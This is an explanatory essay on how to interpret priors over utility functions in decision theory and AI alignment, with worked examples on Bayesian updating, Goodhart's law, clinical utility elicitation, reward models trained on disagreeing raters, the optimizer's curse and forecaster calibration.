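# Is a Prior over Utility Functions an Objective Distribution or a Model of Subjective Uncertainty?

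## The question and the meanings a prior can have

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, which is higher the better the outcome is or the more someone prefers it. Decision theorists use utility functions to work out what a person or a machine should do when the results of an action are uncertain. For each action, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the standard advice is to choose the action with the highest one.

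A walker in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella in hand is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values are 4, 2 and 8 instead, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now comes out ahead, at 4.4 against 4. So the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. (Adding the same constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes nothing.)

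The walker knows what she wants but doesn't know the weather. An artificial agent that acts for somebody else might predict the effects of its actions well enough without knowing the true utility function, meaning the one it should serve, if there is one. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often handle this by giving the agent a list of candidate utility functions with a probability for each. The probabilities it starts with are the prior.

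Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to empty an owner's attic. Emptying it is worth 10 if she wants the space and −20 if she treasures the old papers up there. Leaving it alone is worth 0 either way. If the prior assigns 0.6 to the first candidate utility function and 0.4 to the second, emptying the attic has an expected utility of 6 − 8 = −2, so the assistant should leave it alone.

Now the owner remarks that the attic is a mess. Suppose that owners who want the space make such a remark with probability 0.9, and owners who treasure their papers with probability 0.3. Each of these numbers is a likelihood, the probability of the observation if a given candidate is the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.54 and 0.12, and then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, about 0.82 and 0.18. Emptying the attic now has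 an expected utility of about 4.5, so the assistant starts emptying it. The Bayesian decision rule is to update in this way and then maximise expected utility.

### Why give an agent a distribution at all

Having an agent maximise only the most probable candidate utility function risks running into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it hard. A utility function that is roughly right may be badly wrong in exactly the unusual situations that a powerful optimiser seeks out. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, claimed that an agent could avoid this by representing its uncertainty about the objective, and Abram Demski wrote *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) in reply.

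Sometimes the distribution doesn't affect what the agent does. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes an agent that faces several levers, does not know which of them provides reward, and never gets to see the rewards. It maximises expected reward by pulling the lever most likely to provide it, as it would if it were certain of the most likely hypothesis. The distribution matters when one action can serve several candidates at once. Suppose the assistant could move the papers to the garage, worth 7 if the owner wants the space and −1 if she treasures the papers. An agent that averages over both candidates moves the papers, for an average of 3.8, while one that considers only the more likely candidate empties the attic, for an average of −2.

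A distribution over utility functions also gives the agent a reason to ask what the owner wants, which an agent that treats one utility function as certain doesn't have. Suppose the only choices are to empty the attic or leave it. The assistant with the 0.6 prior can get 0 by leaving it. If it first learns for certain what the owner wants, it empties the attic only when the owner wants that, and gets 6 on average. The answer is therefore worth up to 6 units of utility.

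Demski thinks both benefits are real but limited. The incentive to hedge is fairly weak, because a moderate gain for many candidates can still outweigh a disaster for one. For example, an agent might give even odds to a utility function that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. If an object that works as both is bulkier than either, the agent may do best to gamble on one and ignore the other. One commenter under the essay compared the prior to a net that contains the true utility function and tightens with each question to the overseer. Demski answered that questions bring diminishing returns. At some point the agent stops asking and puts its full effort into maximising the remaining mixture, so what it does then depends a good deal on where the mixture's weights came from.

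### Four things the numbers can be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* includes a puzzle from John Maynard Keynes about two urns of ten balls each. One urn holds five white balls and five black, and the other holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would put the probability of drawing white at 0.5 for both urns, but the first 0.5 describes the urn's contents and the second describes a lack of information. Keynes thought that the two deserved different attitudes. The 0.6 in the assistant's prior could likewise describe an actual proportion or a lack of information, and it has other possible readings too.

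The 0.6 might be a frequency. If a company ships the assistant to ten thousand households, the owner might want the space in six thousand of them. If this household is a random one of the ten thousand, the owner's utility function is a draw from a **sampling distribution of values**, a real process or population with known frequencies, and a survey could show that 0.6 is wrong. But it is hard to choose the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of its author's chance of living to eighty, which presumably differs for men, non-smokers and male non-smokers. The owner of the attic likewise belongs to several populations, including homeowners, retired people and people who keep letters. For an agent that serves one particular person, or humanity as a whole, there may be no population to sample from.

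The 0.6 might instead be somebody's degree of belief, which makes the distribution a **subjective prior**. One traditional way to define a degree of belief is by betting. A friend of the owner believes to degree 0.6 that she wants the space if 0.6 units is the price at which he would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if she does. Such beliefs have to be coherent. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.75 and its denial to degree 0.30 would pay 1.05 units for a pair of bets that is certain to return 1 unit. Strict subjective Bayesians require only that people have coherent beliefs and update them on evidence. The friend may believe the claim to degree 0.6 and the designer to degree 0.9 without either having made a mistake, so anyone who defends a prior as subjective has to say whose belief it is.

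Knowledge of frequencies can guide beliefs through what the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle: if a rational agent at the start of inquiry supposes that the chance of an event is *x*, and has no evidence about the event except evidence about its chance, its degree of belief in the event on that supposition is *x*. Someone who knows the sampling distribution therefore knows what to believe about a random household. The connection does not run the other way, because a person can hold a firm belief without there being a population whose frequencies match it.

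An **objective Bayesian prior** is supposed to be the distribution that anyone with the same information rationally ought to adopt. The best-known rule for finding one is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. By this rule, an assistant that knows nothing about the owner would start from 0.5 and 0.5, and a designer who chose 0.9 would be wrong. "Objective" here means that everyone with the same information ought to agree on the prior, not that half of all owners want the space. People also use the word for frequencies and physical chances, so they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a prior is objective.

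The last possibility is that a designer chose 0.6 because it worked. In trials, higher numbers may have made the assistant too quick to throw things away. This is an **engineered prior**, and statisticians choose priors similarly when they want to keep estimates within a reasonable range. The closest approach in philosophy is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls forward-looking Bayesianism, which involves deciding how beliefs should behave once the evidence comes in, then working backwards to a prior that makes them behave that way. But forward-looking Bayesians are still telling people what to believe, while the engineer need not believe 0.6 and judges it by how the assistant performs.

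The calculation is the same in all four cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the formalism of expected utility works equally well whether the probabilities are read as beliefs, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The reading matters when we ask why the agent ought to maximise the result.

### Demski's dilemma

Demski wrote the 2019 essay partly to retract his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least one form of Goodhart's law. He examines the argument that once we have put our uncertainty about the utility function into a probability distribution, the best we can do is maximise expected value, and anything else is a mistake in decision theory. He asks what the distribution would have to be for this to hold.

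If the true utility function is a draw from the prior, and the prior also covers everything that can count as evidence, he accepts the argument completely. Maximising expectation is then objectively the best strategy, and every type of Goodhart problem disappears, because the model already gives the right probabilities to the extreme cases where a measure and its target diverge, and to any adversary who might exploit the gap. But he doesn't think anyone has such a distribution. Designers and their machines are small parts of the world they would have to describe, and the world is far more complicated than any distribution they can explicitly use.

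Demski also accepts the argument for someone whose distribution states her precise subjective uncertainty, which requires no population or random draw. But the numbers in an actual program will not be anyone's precise beliefs, and he doubts how far people have precise beliefs at all.

So the prior that somebody implements usually meets neither condition, and its designer has to hope that it is "good enough". Demski finds it hard to say what "good enough" means here. A common fallback is realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the candidates, which he considers weaker but still problematic. In the discussion under the essay, he says that the case for maximising expected utility is not clear, and that one would want it to be clear for a powerful system, but he does not conclude that maximising expected utility is wrong.

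The two conditions Demski accepts both support maximising expected utility, but they secure different benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the arguments for doing so into long-run arguments, on which the policy does well over many decisions, and arguments from representation theorems, on which anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of rationality already maximises some expected utility. Long-run arguments need probabilities that match what happens. Arguments from representation theorems secure consistency, and they don't require accurate beliefs. Someone with exact but badly mistaken beliefs therefore fully meets Demski's second condition, and is right to maximise according to those beliefs, but may still lose on average.

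### Why the rule is best when the model is true

The first condition supports a proof, and a short one. Let $u$ be a utility function and $e$ a piece of evidence. The world draws $u$ with probability $P(u)$ and then produces $e$ with probability $P(e\mid u)$. A policy $d$ assigns an act $d(e)$ to every $e$ the agent might see. Averaged over everything the world might draw, the policy earns

$$V(d)=\sum_{u}\sum_{e}P(u)\,P(e\mid u)\,u(d(e)).$$

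The product $P(u)\,P(e\mid u)$ is the probability of getting both $u$ and $e$, and $P(e)\,P(u\mid e)$ is the same probability in a different order. Hence

$$V(d)=\sum_{e}P(e)\left[\sum_{u}P(u\mid e)\,u(d(e))\right].$$

The bracketed term is the expected utility of the chosen act under the posterior. The act chosen for one piece of evidence affects only the term for that evidence, so the Bayesian decision rule maximizes every term at once. Since $P(e)$ is never negative, no other policy has a higher $V$.

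In the attic example, the rule is to empty the attic if the owner makes the remark and otherwise leave it alone. This yields an average of 0.54 × 10 − 0.12 × 20 = 3 per household, compared with −2 for always emptying and 0 for never emptying. The guarantee covers only the average, and in 12 households out of 100 the assistant still throws out papers that the owner treasured. It also assumes that the 10 and the −20, which come from different utility functions, are on the same scale, since otherwise the sum in the bracket is meaningless.

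The *AISC team report* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, gives a companion result. A Bayesian agent chooses the act that looks best, but the value it predicts for that act still equals, on average, the value it obtains. This is because the distribution the agent uses is the same one that generates the true values.

### When the agent has Q and the values come from P

Without that identity, the agent's distribution $Q$ can differ from $P$, the distribution the true values come from. The agent then chooses the act $a$ that maximises $\sum_u Q(u\mid e)\,u(a)$, but the average utility it receives from that act is $\sum_u P(u\mid e)\,u(a)$. The proof does not show that the same act maximises both sums.

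In the attic example, before the owner has said anything, the assistant uses $Q$ = (0.9, 0.1), expects 9 − 2 = 7 from emptying the attic, and empties it. With $P$ = (0.6, 0.4), the average result is 6 − 8 = −2, which is 9 below the assistant's forecast and worse than leaving the attic alone. The assistant also undervalues the owner's answer. It calculates that certainty about her wishes would raise the expected result from 7 to 9, so it will ask only if asking reduces the result by at most 2. If asking reduces the result by 3, an agent that had $P$ would ask and do 3 better on average than by leaving the attic alone, while this assistant would empty the attic without asking.

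Some errors in $Q$ are harmless. Emptying the attic has positive expected utility only when the first candidate has a probability above two thirds. An agent with $Q$ = (0.2, 0.8) is further from $P$ than the one with 0.9, but it still correctly leaves the attic alone. An engineered prior can therefore be false and still lead to the right acts. Whether it does depends on which acts are available, and an agent that searches through a great many of them is likely to find some where its errors matter. The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law, because the expected utility under $Q$ has become a proxy for the expected utility under $P$, and the agent is maximising the proxy.

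The agent could also be uncertain about $Q$. Suppose it assigns even odds to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). These average to (0.75, 0.25), so emptying the attic has an expected utility of 2.5, and the assistant empties it and gets −2, as before. The team found that this pattern is general, because a distribution over distributions is another estimate, with a Goodhart problem one level up. Their intuition is that further levels do not help, since $Q$ was already meant to include everything the agent knew, but they offer only an attempt at an argument for this.

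A correct prior is not sufficient either, which is why Demski's first condition includes a clause about evidence. Suppose the assistant starts with the correct prior, 0.6 and 0.4, and hears the owner's remark about the mess. It believes that owners who treasure their papers say such things with probability 0.3, but the real figure is 0.9 because they have forgotten what is in the boxes. The remark therefore carries no information. The assistant's posterior still rises to 0.82, and it expects about 4.5 from emptying the attic, but the average result among owners who make the remark is −2.

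All of these comparisons assume that $P$ exists. The *AISC team report* calls it the ideal belief distribution, which an agent would reach by Bayesian updating from a well-specified prior, with all of its explicit and implicit knowledge included. In the simplest case, the world literally samples an outcome, as when someone rolls a die, and the agent knows the odds. Beyond that case, the team says it is confused about what makes a distribution ideal and whether each situation has only one. A company with ten thousand households could measure $P$ by counting. If there is only one owner and she was not drawn from a population, the −2 is an average over people who do not exist, unless $P$ represents someone else's beliefs about her.

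## Utilities measured in a population of patients and users

Doctors who advise pregnant women on prenatal testing face the assistant's problem with each new patient. Two tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, can detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, but both raise the risk of miscarriage. Whether a woman should have one depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors often avoided the problem by using a single utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35.

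Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) proposed treating each new patient's utility function as a draw from a known distribution, which a clinic could estimate from earlier patients' answers. This distribution describes a real population whose utilities were measured. Chajewska and Koller explained the estimation method in a companion paper, *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), to the three-author paper, *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*.

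### What the researchers measured

An outcome in the model combines five things: which test the woman had, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether and how she lost the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she can have a successful pregnancy later. There are 108 combinations, but interviewers can cover only about ten an hour, and people contradict themselves more as they tire.

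The usual interview method is the standard gamble. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any other outcome, the interviewer offers the woman a choice between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The *p* at which she is indifferent is her utility for that outcome.

The data came from an earlier study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 51 of 70 women completed an interview about 22 outcomes. The interview used both the standard gamble and a visual analogue scale, on which people mark how good an outcome is along a line. The two methods give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller treated the results as two separate databases. The difference limits how objective the prior can be. Anyone could repeat the survey and check the frequencies of the answers, but those frequencies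 depend on the method, and interviewing more women would not show which method measures what they really value. People who have lived through an outcome also tend to rate it higher than people who only imagine it.

### How to get a prior from earlier patients

Statisticians call the general method empirical Bayes. They estimate a prior from many earlier cases, then apply Bayes' rule to each new case as if the estimate were the true distribution.

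Take a single outcome, and suppose that earlier patients' answers have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.05. Some of this variance comes from real differences between women, and some is noise, because the same woman might answer differently tomorrow. Asking some of them twice shows how large the noise is. If its variance is 0.01, the other 0.04 is variation between women. The prior for the next patient's utility therefore has mean $\mu = 0.6$ and variance $\tau^2 = 0.04$, and her answer $y$ has noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the best estimate of her utility is

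$$\hat u=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,y+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\mu .$$

If she answers 0.9, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Over many patients, the mean squared error is 0.008, compared with 0.01 for a clinic that uses the answers unadjusted. Some women who answer 0.9 really have a utility of 0.9, and the adjustment makes their estimates less accurate.

Chajewska and Koller did this for all the outcomes together. They assumed that a woman's utility function is a sum of smaller functions, each depending on only a few of the five attributes, so that a modest number of coefficients can replace the 108 utilities. They also assumed that the population contains several types of women, that the coefficients within each type follow a Gaussian distribution, and that each woman is an independent draw. The women's types are unknown, so the fitting algorithm starts from a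 guess. It estimates each woman's coefficients and the probability that she belongs to each type, uses these estimates to revise the types, and repeats until the estimates settle.

The parameters of each type also need priors, partly to smooth estimates based on little data. The update rule treats the initial guess at a type's mean as if it were data from some number of imaginary patients. If that number is 5, the guess gets 5/56 of the weight when a type contains 51 real patients, but 5/22 when it contains only 17. So the measured prior depends on an engineered one, whose influence grows as the researchers divide the population into more types.

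They tried models with one, two and three types, and a three-type model scored best in both databases. They took this as evidence that distinct subpopulations exist, but said the database was too small to treat the models as the true structure. In their tests on artificial data with two types and only 12 outcomes, samples of 10 to 100 always produced one type for whom all the attributes interact and one for whom none do, whatever the truth was. The algorithm needed 1,000 to 5,000 samples to get the structure right or nearly right. These results suggest that 51 women are too few to show that there are three types.

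### Choosing what to ask the next patient

Suppose strategy $s$ leads to outcome $o$ with probability $P(o\mid s)$. Averaging its expected utility over the possible utility functions gives

$$\sum_u P(u)\sum_o P(o\mid s)\,u(o)=\sum_o P(o\mid s)\,\bar u(o),$$

where $\bar u(o)$ is the mean utility of $o$. The program therefore needs only the means to pick a strategy. If it asks no questions, it gives every woman with the same medical circumstances the same advice, much as the doctors did. The rest of the distribution matters because it shows which questions are worth asking.

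Each question asks whether the woman's utility for some outcome is above a certain number. Suppose option A is worth 0.6 to everyone, and option B leads to an outcome whose utility is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. B is worth 0.5 on average, so the program would recommend A. If it first asks whether her utility for B's outcome is above 0.6, she says yes with probability 0.25, in which case B is worth 0.65 on average and the program recommends B instead. The question therefore raises the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.6125. Asking whether her utility is above 0.5 gains nothing, because after a yes B is worth 0.6 on average, the same as A. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best number to ask about is always one at which two strategies have equal expected utility, so the program only has to check a limited list of numbers.

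The program stops asking questions when the expected loss falls below a threshold. The loss is how much worse the program's recommended strategy is than the woman's best strategy, measured by her own utilities, and the program averages it over the utility functions she might still have. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. Even so, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* describes this work as the main exception to a general neglect of the trade-off between the effort of questioning people and the quality of the resulting decision.

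To test the program, the researchers estimated the distribution from four fifths of the 51 women, tried it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The database was too small to estimate types or correlations, so they used a Gaussian that treats a woman's utilities for different outcomes as independent. Depending on the mother's age, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a looser threshold and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. Average losses were 0.01 to 0.04 with the looser threshold and 0.001 to 0.015 with the stricter one, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The program usually overestimated its losses, so it tended not to stop too early. But the largest individual loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one.

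### Why the average means something here

The proof that no policy beats the Bayesian decision rule on average assumes that the true utility functions are drawn from a distribution $P$. For the clinic, $P$ is a fact about its patients. The average is over the women who will actually come to the clinic, so if it uses a worse rule, those women will do worse on average by their own utilities.

The clinic's estimate $Q$ still differs from $P$, but statisticians can say roughly how much. In the example with a variance of 0.05, the mean of 51 answers would typically be off by about 0.03, and the mean of 5,100 by about 0.003. Demski found it hard to say what would make a prior good enough, but here one can measure how much patients lose when the clinic uses $Q$. The researchers thought it quite likely that a woman's utilities for related outcomes are correlated, yet they used a plain Gaussian, so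 nobody had to believe it. It was an engineered prior that they could test against the population.

They described the distribution both as the one the patient's utilities are drawn from and as "our beliefs" about her. By the Principal Principle, it can be both, as long as the doctor knows nothing else that bears on her utilities.

The average also depends on how each patient's utilities are scaled, not only on how many patients hold each utility function. Boutilier (2003) discusses averaging a decision's expected utility over utility functions, which he calls expected expected utility, and points out that which decision ranks highest depends on how each utility function is represented. Multiplying all of one woman's utilities by ten leaves her own choices the same but can change which option has the highest average. The clinic avoids this by putting every woman's utilities on a scale from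 0 to 1, which assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to each woman.

### Which population is she from?

Philosophers call the problem of choosing a population the reference class problem, and in the attic example this choice can change the decision. Suppose that 3,000 of the ten thousand owners keep old letters. Only 900 of them want the space, compared with 5,100 of the other 7,000. An assistant that uses the overall figure of 0.6 never empties an attic, and gets 0. An assistant that first checks whether each owner keeps letters empties only the attics of the 7,000 who don't, and averages 1.3 per household. Both assistants have accurate figures for the class they use.

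This suggests using the narrowest class available, which never makes the average worse if the figures are accurate. But narrower classes contain fewer people. Chajewska and colleagues ran their tests separately for each age of mother, but had so few women that they used the same utility functions for all ages. They also mention practitioners' finding that women who know a child with Down's syndrome tend to rate outcomes involving such a child lower. A clinic's 51 records would hardly be enough to divide by both the mother's age and whether she knows such a child.

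Empirical Bayes can help by treating the groups, like the patients, as draws from a distribution, and pulling the average of a small group towards the average of all patients. Somebody still has to decide which groups to form. If the clinic keeps adding details about the patient, it ends up with a group that contains only her and provides no frequencies.

The sample may also leave out people like her. The women in the San Francisco study came from a counselling session for patients who had not yet decided whether to be tested or which test to have. A woman who had already refused testing would not have been there, and her utilities may well be unusual.

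Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, object that a manager facing a business decision is unlikely to have a distribution of other managers' utilities at hand, though a survey of other managers could supply one. Their method uses no prior. It asks enough questions to work out the person's whole utility function, and keeps the number of questions manageable by using the way the function breaks into parts.

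### Raters who disagree

Companies that build chatbots also collect judgements from a population. Their raters compare pairs of responses, and a program called a reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices. The company then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

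$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. If 60% of the judgements favour A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The difference is 0.41 whether every rater slightly prefers A and answers a bit erratically, or six raters in ten always choose A and the other four always choose B. In the first case, the chatbot can give everyone A and few people will mind much. In the second, A is wrong for four users in ten, so it would be worth finding out which kind of user is asking. The score also doesn't measure how much people care. If the attic owners voted, 60% would choose emptying, so a reward model would score emptying higher even though its average utility is −2.

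*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' judgements but that the reward model doesn't get, such as which rater made the judgement. Its method estimates a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. This can help detect hidden context, and lets a developer avoid responses that would be very bad for some people. The paper doesn't establish when the estimated distributions are accurate. A 60–40 split on one pair can't determine them, so they have to depend on other comparisons or on assumptions. Recording who made each judgement, and sometimes repeating a question, would help distinguish noise, where raters contradict themselves, from disagreement, where raters are consistent but differ from one another. The clinic was in a better position because it had a full set of answers from each woman.

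Differences between owners make an assistant with one owner uncertain about her, and it can reduce that uncertainty by asking her. For a company that has to set one rule for all ten thousand households, those differences are not uncertainty. If it wants the best average and has counted 6,000 owners of one kind and 4,000 of the other, it knows that emptying every attic averages −2. A survey of 100 random owners would estimate that average to within about 1.5, and a survey of 2,500 to within about 0.3, but the owners would disagree just as much after the larger survey.

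### Treating a single case as a draw

An agent meant to serve humanity is more like the company than the assistant. It could survey people to learn how their values differ, but humanity's utility function, if it has one, is not that of a randomly chosen person. It might be a combination of everyone's utility functions, or what people would want after long reflection, and the agent would be uncertain how to combine them or where the reflection would lead. Because there is only one humanity, the agent could not observe how often each possibility turns out to be correct.

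An agent can still reason as if humanity's values were drawn from a population, because the proof works for any distribution substituted for $P$. But suppose that humanity's choice has the same payoffs as the attic, and two designers imagine different populations of humanities, one in which 60% have the first utility function and one in which 90% do. The first designer's agent leaves things alone and the second's goes ahead, and each designer can prove that her policy does best on average in the population she imagined. Neither proof gives the other designer a reason to change her mind, and even finding out the true utility function would not show which percentage was right.

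A better version of the reply uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's. If someone thinks that the order of the cases in an endless series makes no difference, her beliefs about the series have the same form as beliefs about draws from an unknown distribution. She can treat the cases as draws without claiming that anything random produced them. This works well for patients, because she can learn about later patients from earlier ones. With only one case, she has no earlier ones to learn from, and the theorem doesn't determine what her starting probability should be.

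She could also treat her own judgements as the population. If about 60% of the claims she has believed to degree 0.6 turned out to be true, then she is well calibrated at that level, and acting on such beliefs should work well on average over her decisions. But people can check their calibration only on questions whose answers they eventually learn, and they may be much worse at judging what humanity values. A good average also helps her only if no single decision outweighs all the others, and this decision might.

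## Correcting the estimate for the best-looking option

Someone who compares several options can make estimates that are right on average and still expect too much from the option she picks. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options that are each worth 0. Each estimate has its own random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. They named this effect the optimizer's curse.

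They define an option's "true value" as the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would give. For an agent that doesn't know which utility function to serve, we can treat an option's utility under the true utility function as its true value, and its score on the agent's proxy as the estimate. The prior over utility functions then implies a prior over each option's true value.

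The curse doesn't depend on the errors being normal or the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let $v_c$ and $\mu_c$ be the estimate and true value of the chosen option, and $v_b$ and $\mu_b$ those of the option that is really best. Then $v_c\ge v_b$, since otherwise the agent would have chosen differently, and $\mu_c\le\mu_b$. Hence

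$$v_c-\mu_c\;\ge\;v_b-\mu_b .$$

The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

With ten equally good options, the average disappointment rises from 0.85 to 1.54. It falls when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed in a correction to an error in their simulation.) It also falls when the estimates share errors, since an error that raises all of them equally doesn't favour any option.

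The choice may still be good. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is an over-optimistic forecast, and that with three equally good options, no choice is bad. The forecast matters when the agent uses it to decide something else, such as whether to act at all.

### Why the Bayesian correction works

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true value $\mu$ of an option has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the error has variance $\sigma^2$. After an estimate $v$, Bayes' rule makes the posterior density of $\mu$ proportional to

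$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(v-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Completing the square turns the exponent into

$$-\frac12\left(\frac1{\tau^2}+\frac1{\sigma^2}\right)(\mu-kv)^2+\text{a term without }\mu,\qquad k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The posterior is therefore normal with mean $kv$. If both variances are 1, $k$ is one half, and the agent should halve every estimate. The clinic moved its patients' answers towards the average in the same way.

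Now suppose the agent corrects all its estimates and picks the option $c$ with the highest posterior mean $m_c$. Write $V$ for the whole list of estimates. The average disappointment is

$$E[m_c-\mu_c]=E_V\big[m_c-E[\mu_c\mid V]\big]=0.$$

$V$ determines the choice of $c$, and $m_c$ is by definition the expected value of $\mu_c$ given $V$. The agent has therefore already taken into account everything it used to choose $c$, so the selection adds no further bias. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning". The raw estimates are right on average for given true values, but the person deciding knows only the estimates.

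For example, if three true values come from the prior with variance 1, the highest raw estimate averages 1.20. The agent halves it to 0.60, which matches the average true value of the option it picks.

The correction can also change which option ranks highest. With the same prior, an estimate of 2 whose error variance is 0.25 becomes 1.6, while an estimate of 3 whose error variance is 4 becomes only 0.6. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the method in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, one of the essays Demski was answering. A commenter there wasn't sure what prior to use.

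That matters because the proof averages over true values drawn from the prior. If the three true values are always exactly 0, an agent that halves its estimates still expects about 0.42 from the best-looking option, but gets 0. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in online experiments at Meta. A company that tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones needs no correction beyond the usual posterior, because each test has a new true effect. But if it tests one change repeatedly and estimates the effect using only the tests that went well, it needs a further correction.

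### When the prior is too wide

Suppose the agent assumes that true values have variance 1, but the real variance is 0.25. The error variance is 1, as the agent believes. It sees an estimate of 3 and corrects it to 1.5. Among options with that estimate, though, the true average is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+1}\times 3=0.6 .$$

The agent has removed half of the estimate when it should have removed four fifths. If a safe option worth 1 is available, the agent wrongly rejects it and loses 0.4 on average. The two priors lead to different decisions whenever the estimate is between 2 and 5.

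The shortfall is 0.3 times the uncorrected estimate, so it grows as the agent searches through more options. With three options, the agent expects an average of 0.47 from the best-looking one and gets 0.19. With a thousand it expects 1.81 and gets 0.72, and with a million it expects 2.72 and gets 1.09. In this example, more searching still finds better options.

A very wide prior hardly corrects the estimates, so the Bayesian rule becomes almost the same as taking raw estimates at face value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) addresses the puzzle of how the rule can still be free of disappointment. If the true values really were as spread out as the prior, errors would seldom change which option came top. But the rule no longer prevents disappointment if the agent's prior is wide and the true values are not. According to the post, this is likely to be the usual case,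 because people who don't know much about the true values tend to choose wide priors.

Designers often widen a prior to avoid overconfidence, and Demski asks why that should be enough. In this example, widening the prior makes the agent overconfident about high estimates. A prior that is too narrow makes the agent pass up good options. If it assumed a variance of 0.25 and the real variance were 1, it would value an option estimated at 3 at only 0.6, when such options are worth 1.5.

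### Predictable to whom?

The claim Demski retracted was about predictable disappointment. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he says that whether Bayesian reasoning eliminates such disappointment depends on what "predictable" means. An agent that expects 1.5 cannot use its own prior to predict that it will get less. But someone who compared its forecasts with the results over many options would find that the results average 0.4 times the forecast, and could improve the forecasts by multiplying each by 0.4.

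He therefore asks for calibrated estimates, which he defines as ones that can't be systematically corrected up or down as a function of the expected value. The agent with the wrong variance isn't calibrated, though it followed Bayes' rule exactly.

It might not become calibrated with experience either. Suppose its prior fixes the variance at 1 and treats the options as independent. It could then see the true values of ten thousand options and still forecast a true value of 1.5 for the next option estimated at 3, because its own assumptions make those results irrelevant to the next option. To learn from them, it needs a prior that leaves the variance open. If that prior gives some weight to a variance of 0.25, and the rest of the model is right, the results will move it towards the correct factor. As Demski points out, Bayesian updating can produce calibration under this realizability assumption,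 but we might want calibration even when the assumption fails.

### Dawid's well-calibrated Bayesian

One theorem may seem to give Bayesians calibration for free. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. He is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which he gives 30%, and similarly for other numbers. Pick any endless series of days, using only what he knows before each outcome. Let $p_k$ be the proportion of rainy days among those picked up to day $k$, and $\pi_k$ his average forecast for them. If his forecasts all come from one coherent probability distribution $\Pi$, then with $\Pi$-probability one

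$$p_k-\pi_k\to 0 .$$

Dawid proves a similar result for forecasts of quantities, such as temperatures or the values of options, as long as their variance is bounded.

The phrase "with $\Pi$-probability one" matters because $\Pi$ is the forecaster's own distribution. The theorem implies that he is certain he will be calibrated, but not that he will be. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, but Kadane expects him to be wrong within a few days.

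Dawid found the result troubling. A coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, however badly he has done so far. If 80% of temperatures have come out above his median forecasts, he must regard this as a coincidence. Adjusting his future forecasts to allow for the pattern would be incoherent.

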